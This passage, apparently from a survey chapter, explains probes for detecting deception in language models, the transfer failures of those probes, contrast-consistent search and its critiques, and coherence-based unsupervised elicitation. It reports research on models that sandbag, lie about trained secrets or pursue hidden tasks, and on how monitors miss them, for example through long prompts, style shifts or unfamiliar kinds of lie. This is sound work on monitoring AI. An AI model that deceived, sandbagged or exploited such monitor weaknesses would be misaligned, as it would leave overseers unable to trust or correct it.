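Researchers often compare probes by *AUROC*, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If two deceptive responses score 5 and 2, and two honest ones score 3 and 1, the deceptive response scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

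### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose researchers train a probe, then test it on n new examples drawn independently from the same source as the cases it will be used on. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate lies within √(ln 40 / 2n) of the measured one with probability at least 95%. With 1,000 examples, that margin is 4.3 percentage points. This bound holds for any classifier and requires no knowledge of how the model works.

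Researchers have to test a probe on examples it wasn't trained on. A linear probe with 4,000 weights and a constant can fit any labels on almost any set of 4,001 examples, so a perfect score on the training data may not be evidence that the probe detects deception.

This guarantee covers only agreement with the labels on one source of data. A safety monitor also needs deception to lie along the same direction across situations, so that a probe trained on lies about trivia still works when a model hides a crime from its manager. The probe must also detect deception itself, not something that accompanies it in the training data, such as an instruction to play a character. No theorem guarantees either condition, and one can fail while the other holds. For example, a probe may detect one kind of lie for the right reason but miss another kind because the model represents it along a different direction.

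### Control tasks and unused information

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, whatever the activations represent. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also created a *control task*, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can only succeed at this task by recognising words and memorising their tags. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

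| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes have nearly the same accuracy, but the large nonlinear probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make individual words easier to identify.

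A probe can be highly selective, meaning that it does well on the real labels and badly on random ones, and still be useless as a lie detector. If every deceptive example in a training set also had a longer prompt, a probe that used only prompt length would be highly selective. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the probed property, but for deception that inference goes too far.

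A probe may also find information that the model does not use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites evidence that probes can recover linguistic properties that a model did not need for the task it was trained on. Its method tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how much worse the model then performs. A monitor can work with information the model ignores, but it is less dependable, because later training could move or erase that information without visibly changing the model's behaviour.

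### When two labels always agree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) introduces a game that shows how a probe can pass a held-out test without anyone knowing what the probe measures. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and tell a rival the opposite. Suppose we train a probe for the truth on ally conversations only. The true bit and the expected answer are always identical in these conversations, so a truth probe and an expected-answer probe have the same training labels and are the same probe. In rival conversations the two labels are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the truth is a, its AUROC for the expected answer is 1 − a.

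Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it lied to the rival every time. The ally-trained probe then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them, and the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide what it knew. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, some of them from rival conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate why it did better. The bit was also in the prompt, and the probe may simply have found a copy of it.

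In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, a series of differently worded prompts. For one wording, two probes both had perfect accuracy on held-out ally conversations, but in rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

### The 2025 deception probe

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which used Llama-3.3-70B. In one training set, each simple factual statement appeared once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The response text was the same in both cases, with its ending left out. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that a statement cut off at "The blue whale is the" is not yet true or false, so the probe has to pick up the effect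 of the instruction. A second training set used responses to simple roleplaying scenarios.

They then tested on more elaborate deception. In one setting the model concealed insider trading, and in another it *sandbagged*, deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chat, they reported catching 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

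This was much better evidence than a held-out test, since the probe was trained on one-line facts and tested on strategic deception. But Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could change recall a lot. Natarajan and colleagues noted that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, not from the average score of each response as the original paper described. With this corrected, recall on the roleplaying test fell from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC involves no threshold, so the correction doesn't change the reported values of 0.96 to 0.999. But anyone who planned a monitor around the 96% figure would have missed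 more than a quarter of the deceptive responses.

### Later transfer tests

An independent replication in 2026 first recomputed the published AUROC values from the scores released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and matched them exactly. The replication then trained probes for five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using one of three datasets for each probe: roleplaying, insider trading or sandbagging. On held-out examples from the training dataset, each model's mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across 30 tests on a dataset other than the one used for training, the mean AUROC was 0.468.

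That average is close to chance, but 11 of the 30 results were below 0.5, some of them far below. Probes trained on roleplaying scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging for all five models, which means they tended to rank the deceptive responses as more honest. Flipping the sign would turn these probes into fairly good detectors, but a user would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know to flip it. The small models were also run on responses written by the 70B model rather than their own, and the sandbagging data were multiple-choice answers while the roleplaying data were dialogues. Because of these differences, the results don't refute the original ones, but they do show that the same method can fail completely on smaller models.

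Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, one of those five models. Their roleplaying probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging, which means it ranked responses weakly in the right order. The replication had found 0.157, which means its probe ranked them strongly in the wrong order. Yoo and Skapars used activations from about halfway up the network, while the replication used activations from about a quarter of the way up, which may explain part of the gap. Whether or not it does, choices that look like technical details can reverse the order in which a probe ranks responses.

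Their probe did better on the two insider-trading tests, scoring 0.706 and 0.874. Yoo and Skapars then asked whether the activations lacked the information or the probe had picked the wrong direction. They reduced the activations to the 100 directions in which the roleplaying data varied most and trained new probes on the test datasets in that space. These scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the information was present. Weights trained only on roleplaying came close to these scores when the probe was restricted to the right 8 to 15 of the 100 directions, but finding those directions required labelled examples from the test data. When a language model instead chose directions from descriptions of what each one seemed to represent, one insider-trading score rose from 0.706 to 0.881, but the sandbagging score rose only from 0.606 to 0.662.

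Part of the difficulty is that people use "deception" for many different things. Natarajan and colleagues tested the 2025 recipe on ten deception datasets with Gemma-2-9B. The AUROC was 0.984 on one and 0.374 on another, with a mean of 0.689. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Across 2,000 probes that the researchers trained with different settings, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

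Natarajan and colleagues wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Using the best probe for each of the ten datasets brought the mean score to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because they chose the probes after seeing the test results. The best single probe for all ten, chosen on separate data, reached 0.721. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. This is sensible when the threat is known, but it helps little with kinds of deception the organisation didn't foresee.

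A change in writing style alone can also make a probe fail. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored the mean AUROC to about 0.98, including on styles the probes had not seen, which suggests that narrow training data caused the failure. Probes still failed to transfer between domains of deception, and a single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. Probes that used five or more dimensions recovered the signal, which is evidence against one fixed deception direction in these models.

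### Probes for harmful requests

Developers also want to detect users who ask for help with something dangerous. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for this on seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe learned to separate one set of harmful requests from one set of harmless ones, and was at least 98% accurate on held-out examples from those sets. On harmful requests from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, no probe recognised more than 43.4%. The worst was a probe for Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench and 0.4% on AdvBench.

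A detector that had learned nothing would do better. One likely explanation is that this probe's harmful training examples were mostly questions and its harmless ones mostly instructions. AdvBench requests are instructions, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would classify nearly all of them as harmless.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence that the probes were responding to phrasing. They had a language model replace the harmful content of requests while keeping the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes still classed between 63% and 92% of the altered requests as harmful. When the language model also reworded the requests, the probes correctly classed at least 82.7% as harmless. The probes also responded to alarming words, wrongly classing between 40% and 80% of harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process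 (a running computer program), as harmful.

A simple baseline would have raised suspicions earlier. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original held-out tests. When word counts do that well, a probe's high score is no evidence that it has found anything deeper than wording. But training on two narrow datasets is a severe limitation, so the study doesn't show that probes with broader training must fail in the same way.

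### Is linearity the problem?

The probe's simplicity might explain these failures, since a weighted sum cannot express much. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested a far more flexible detector in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, work done partly at Anthropic. They fine-tuned whole Gemma 3 language models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie. They elicited lies in 12 settings, trained the models on half of the lie types and tested them on the other half.

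AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training. On new types it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above the same models when prompted without fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Detectors trained on other lies were almost useless for detecting sandbagging. Detectors tended to transfer successfully between settings that looked alike, such as from one false claim of inability to another.

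So a nonlinear detector with far more capacity can fail much as a linear probe does. The comparison is imperfect because Hopkins and colleagues had trouble establishing which responses were lies. A second check changed about a quarter of their labels, and some responses labeled as lies may have been confusion or role-play. A detector trained on unreliable labels may learn the surface features of each setting because it has no better signal to learn from.

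Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, had much more success, which they attribute to a larger training set and more flexible probes. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and kept to a narrow kind of lie, in which the model contradicts something already established in the conversation. Such lies are easier to label, and they estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. They then tested the probes on AI agents that were carrying out a hidden task alongside the one the user requested.

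For most of the larger models, linear and nonlinear probes were within 0.05 of each other in AUROC. The exception was Kimi K3, a large Chinese open model, where a set of linear probes scored 0.89, a nonlinear version with the same input 0.94, and probes that also combined information across many tokens 0.98. More training data helped throughout. Performance improved as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts, and had not levelled off.

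The best probes in this study scored 0.987 on one agent benchmark, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. This is the strongest evidence so far that a probe can work in situations unlike its training data, but the probes had help that a real monitor would not have. The researchers instructed the agents to pursue the hidden tasks, worded the follow-up question differently for each benchmark, and used the test data to set the thresholds for a 1% false positive rate.

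### Models trained to lie

An instruction to lie leaves traces in a model's activations that might be absent when a model has its own reasons to lie. So Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One family deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, and another invented academic citations. A probe built by the 2025 recipe had a median *balanced accuracy* (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 when instructions made the models lie, but 0.52 on the models with trained secrets. Guessing gives 0.5.

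The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but the threshold from ordinary chat no longer separated them. For one secret, Cooney and colleagues also used instructions instead of fine-tuning to give the model the behaviour. The probe was again at chance, so in this case an unfamiliar kind of lie was enough to make the probe fail.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their own probes on seven such models and one more that they had trained. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. As a simple baseline, they also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible replies. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this baseline and 0.908 for the probe, so most of what the probe detected in these models was apparently available without reading their activations.

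Their lowest AUROC, 0.63, was for the model that sandbags on maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not know about its habit when it denies having it, in which case the denial isn't a lie and the probe was right not to flag it. In support, they found that AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the habit. They may well be right, but anyone can explain away a missed lie by saying that the model believed it, so the explanation needs independent evidence each time. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model is lying requires showing what it believes, which already requires a kind of lie detector.

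### Most alarms are false when deception is rare

Even if a probe keeps its accuracy in use, its alarms may be hard to act on. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 99% of deceptive responses with a 1% false positive rate. A million responses include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest responses, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

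99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%,

or about one in 102. Better recall would hardly help, because a probe that caught all 100 would still raise 9,999 false alarms. The false positive rate has to come down.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million responses | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.0% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49.7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90.8% |

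AUROC does not reflect this problem because it measures how often a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, which does not depend on how rare deception is. Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. By the 3/n rule, an upper bound of 0.01% requires about 30,000 independent honest responses with no false alarms.

The probe in this example can still save a great deal of work by cutting a million responses to about 10,100 while keeping nearly all the deceptive ones. A slower and more expensive check can then examine only the responses that remain. If the second check also had 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, it would flag 98 deceptive responses and 100 honest ones. Their mistakes are often related, however, because both may flag a strange but honest response.

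### Probes in deployed systems

Google uses similar probes in Gemini, its main family of language models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google developed and tested them. It also cites work by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic on probes that detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Both applications detect misuse by people, which is easier to label correctly than deception by a model because a security expert can usually read a request and say whether it is an attack.

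Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data differ from the training data. For example, they set thresholds using ordinary requests unrelated to programming, then measured false alarms on programming requests. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts but also tested them on long ones, which averaged over 900,000 tokens. When choosing a threshold, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack because attacks are rare.

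| Classifier | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The linear probe seemed adequate on short prompts but missed almost every attack in long ones. It averages across tokens, so a harmful request that takes up 90 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one ten-thousandth of the average. A developer who tested only on short prompts would have had no warning of this weakness, and an attacker could have benefited from it without knowing that the probe existed.

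The selected probe is nonlinear, and it takes the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower an attack's score. Kramár and colleagues also trained a probe directly on long prompts, which worked but cost 22 times as much. Deliberate evasion remains a serious weakness of every classifier they tested.

The same arithmetic applies to Gemini's probes as to the imaginary deception probe. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of the selected probe's alarms would be real, given its error rates on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that the probe works best combined with a language model. The probe classifies the clear cases, and the doubtful ones, about 8% of the total, go to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error overlap, and it cost a small fraction of what running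 the language model on every prompt would.

A similar arrangement could use a deception probe to choose which responses to inspect more closely. Developers can already estimate how many false alarms the probe would raise by running it on ordinary traffic. Estimating how much deception it would miss is harder. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers have no real examples of the case that matters most, a highly capable model that lies strategically to protect its own goals, so they can only measure recall on substitutes for it.

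## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth without labels

A supervised deception probe needs labelled examples, but people can't label answers to questions that are too hard for them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to look for truth in a model's activations without labels. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure that few other features of a language model share. If a statement is true, its negation is false, so the probabilities of the two should add to 1. A direction in the activations with this property might reveal what the model represents as true, even when its output is false and no person knows the answer.

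This informal argument relied on the property being rare enough to single out truth. A year later, another team proved that any yes-or-no feature can have it.

### How the search works

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) starts from a set of yes-or-no questions. Researchers turn each question into a *contrast pair*, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They then record the model's activations on both texts.

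The most obvious difference between the two halves is the last word, which has nothing to do with truth. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, then do the same for the "No" texts. After this *normalisation* step, both groups are centred on zero.

A linear probe then converts the activations for each half into a number between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. Call these numbers p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all pairs of

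(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would achieve that without learning anything, so the second term rewards confidence and is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero. The probe's answer to a question is "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

For example, if p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The average of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

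| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Undecided |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | Undecided |

The top two rows have the same loss and opposite answers, so the loss doesn't determine whether a high score means true or false. Burns and colleagues sketched a way to decide this without labels, but in their experiments they used whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, so no reported accuracy could fall below 50%. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect false output from language models, still includes CCS as a baseline and uses training labels to decide which reading to use.

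### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They mainly compared it with zero-shot prompting, or asking the model directly without giving it examples. They calibrated the zero-shot answers by moving the threshold until half came out each way. One model had already trained on nine of the ten datasets, so they left it out of the averages. For the other five, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for calibrated zero-shot prompting and 83.7% for a supervised probe. Its accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

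Another experiment seemed closer to lie detection. Burns and colleagues began each prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, hoping that the model would imitate the wrong answers. For one model, UnifiedQA, zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8%. But they found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. They did not test any model that was actively lying.

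### Any feature can minimise the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a low CCS loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a probe can output h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The two outputs add to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The loss can't go any lower, even though the probe's answer to every question is h.

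Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect probes, using a slightly corrected loss. For any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers. This is plausible because swapping the two probabilities for a question reverses the answer without changing the loss, as the top two rows of the table show, and the same swap works for any selection of questions.

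These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can only detect what the model represents along some direction. To track letter counts, it would need a direction for the combination of an even count and a final "Yes", because its output has to flip between the two halves of each pair. Normalisation removes the effect of the last word alone but can leave such combinations in place. Removing all of them would remove truth as well, since the truth of "Are cats mammals? No" also depends on the question and the last word together. Which combination CCS finds therefore depends on which the model represents most prominently, and that can only be determined by experiment.

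### Bananas and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues ran these experiments mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. CCS classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts. When the researchers ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

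Other probes trained on the same data did not, although they differed only in their random starting weights. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, later removed this dependence by recasting CCS as a problem with an exact solution, and accuracy stayed about the same. This makes the search repeatable, but it gives no new reason to think that the result is truth.

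Real data rarely contain random words like these, so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and stated her opinion of each one, which was positive or negative at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the effect was this clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the last word of the text, so the result doesn't prove that it had found a representation of her beliefs.

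In a subtler version, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt described Alice, who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers in this test.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix the method by clustering contrast pairs and normalising each cluster separately. This can remove a distracting feature that splits the data into clear groups, but the most prominent remaining feature may still not be knowledge.

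### Why good accuracy hid the problem

Burns and colleagues had also applied simpler methods to the same contrast pairs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences between the two halves' activations vary most. It was 70.1% accurate on average, and a clustering method was 70.2% accurate. So applying standard statistics to the contrast pairs achieved about three of the four percentage points that CCS gained over zero-shot prompting, and the new loss added about one.

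Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would. They took this as evidence that the consistency condition does little. But PCA rewards something similar. If a and b are the scores of the two halves along some direction, and both average zero after normalisation, then

variance of (a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab],

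where E is the average over all pairs. This is large when the scores are far from zero and have opposite signs, which is roughly what the confidence and consistency terms ask for. Neither method includes anything specific to truth.

In the original datasets, the correct answer was often the most prominent feature distinguishing the pairs, so a method that finds the most prominent feature would score well. Measuring accuracy on more datasets like these could not have revealed the problem. Jayabahu's ally conversations had the same weakness, because the truth and the expected answer always agreed in them. Farquhar and colleagues revealed the problem by adding a feature unrelated to the correct answer and scoring the probe against both. This test can be as simple as adding one word to each prompt, but it only covers distractions someone has thought of.

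### Can a short list of candidates save the idea?

Burns had expected part of this objection. In a companion essay, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge …" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), he acknowledged that the paper did not show how to distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. He argued that a model probably represents only a few truth-like features at a time. Researchers could list them by repeatedly searching for directions unrelated to those already found, and would then need only a little more information to choose the right one.

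He suggested using questions that only a superhuman model could answer. A feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 0.5 on these, because people don't know the answers, while a feature for the model's own belief should give probabilities near 0 or 1.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because predicting internet text is easier for a model that represents the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Burns answered that a model has little reason to work out what Bill Gates would think about a random question unless the prompt mentions him. The Alice experiments fit both views. Alice's opinion mattered only after the prompt mentioned her, as Burns would expect, but real documents often mention people's opinions.

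The banana result is harder for Burns's proposal to handle. A probe that detects "Banana" is as confident about superhuman questions as about easy ones, so his test would not eliminate it. Checking the probe on a few easy questions with known answers would eliminate it, but the method would then need labels.

### Internal coherence maximisation

In 2025 Burns and others, mostly at Anthropic, returned to the problem with a different method. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM). *Unsupervised elicitation* means getting a model to use what it has already learned on a task without giving it any correct answers. ICM does not look at activations. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels with a high value of

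α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two. To measure mutual predictability, the algorithm shows the model all the labelled examples except one, records the log probability that the model gives to the missing label, and adds up the results over all examples. The contradictions come from simple rules, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. Without such rules, giving every example the same label could score well.

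The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the most likely label under the model, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally keeps one that lowers the score to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Fine-tuning on human-provided labels |
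|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The labels in the last column are the benchmarks' correct answers for the first two tasks and crowdsourced judgements for Alpaca. ICM was also about 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with an average of 60% for five human annotators. Wen and colleagues then used a variant of ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet, which on average performed as well as one trained with human labels.

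Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability answers the objection from Farquhar and colleagues. It does rule out many arbitrary features, because a model that doesn't notice letter counts can't predict one such label from the others. They showed this limit of ICM with a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, on which it did no better than guessing. But if every review came with Alice's opinion, labels based on her opinion could be just as predictable as labels based on the review.

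*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats coherence as a form of regularisation, which means favouring simple solutions to avoid overfitting, and argues that a pretrained model gives the tightest worst-case guarantee of any available starting point. This argument only compares starting points, so it does not guarantee that the most coherent labels are the true ones.

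### Simpler methods and harder tests

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined what produced ICM's results, much as others had done for CCS. Putting a couple of examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many correct labels. Random labels contain no information about the answers, so much of the improvement probably came from making the task and its format clear. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

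They also found that the contradiction check for TruthfulQA used the correct labels. It specified which answers to a question had to share a label, so recognising one false answer could determine the labels of the others. This makes the 90.9% less impressive, though Wen and colleagues had reported that accuracy fell only moderately without the check.

When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the released ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Knowing to stop at the peak would have required correct labels, which a researcher who needs an unsupervised method does not have.

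Many of the same researchers then built tests closer to the intended use. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) compared CCS, PCA, prompting methods and probes trained on easy labelled questions. Instead of ICM, they used the method of feeding predictions back, which takes less compute, so their results are only indirect evidence about ICM.

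When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two maths solutions at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. On a set of political statements, the researchers asked for factual accuracy, but nearly every method's answers matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

Real data may also be imbalanced. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* pointed out in 2023 that every training set in the original CCS experiments contained equal numbers of each answer, and balancing them requires labels. Canavan and colleagues later tested the effect of imbalance on the task of telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the only method with an AUROC above 0.75 was a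 probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B version.

The methods were also overconfident. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, they were about as confident about the political judgements, which have no agreed answer, as about the maths. Combining several probes, or mixing CCS with training on easy labelled questions, helped in some tests but not reliably.

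Unsupervised elicitation can still save labelling work on tasks where people can check a sample of the results. But it appealed to researchers mainly for questions that people can't check, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure on those questions could go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

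## Neural tangent kernel arguments: predicting what training will produce

The tools covered so far examine a model after training. Researchers would benefit more from knowing in advance what training will produce, especially whether a model that behaves well on its training data will behave well elsewhere. Neural tangent kernel theory lets them predict this exactly for one kind of infinitely wide network. Some alignment researchers have hoped that the predictions also hold, at least roughly, for real networks.

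### A network that is linear in its parameters

Write f(x, θ) for a network's output on the input x, and θ₀ for its random parameters before training. If training moves the parameters only a little, a first-order Taylor estimate describes the trained network well:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The neural tangent kernel approximation is linear in the network's parameters, which makes training easy to analyse, but it can be a complicated function of the input x. Influence functions rely on a similar linearisation around the trained parameters instead of the initial ones.

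Suppose the network trains on one example x′ with target y′ and loss ½(y′ − f(x′))². A gradient step of size η changes the parameters by η(y′ − f(x′))∇f(x′, θ₀). According to the estimate, the output on another input x then changes by

η (y′ − f(x′)) K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀)·∇f(x′, θ₀).

K is the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK), and it measures how far training on x′ carries over to x. For example, if K(x′, x′) is 2 and K(x, x′) is 1, then training on x′ until its output has risen by 1 raises the output on x by 0.5. With many training inputs X and targets y, and training continued until the network fits them, the prediction is

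f(x) = f(x, θ₀) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f(X, θ₀)).

If the kernel stays the same throughout training, anyone who can compute it can work out what the network will learn without training the network.

In a real network, the gradients change as the parameters move, so the kernel changes. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this change vanishes as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. Their theorem covers fully connected networks whose weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with each layer's weighted sum divided by the square root of the number of units feeding into it. The activation function must be smooth, and training must be continuous instead of in steps. Under these assumptions, the starting kernel approaches a fixed limit that depends only on the network's depth, activation function and initial variance. The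 kernel then stays at that limit for any fixed length of training if the total training signal remains bounded, as it does for squared error.

Later theorems show that the distance between the kernel at initialization and its infinite-width limit shrinks roughly as 1/√m, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. But the constant factor depends on depth, in some proofs exponentially, so a user can't tell from the rate alone whether a particular network is wide enough.

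### Why the hidden units stop changing

A network with one hidden layer shows where the result comes from. Let

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

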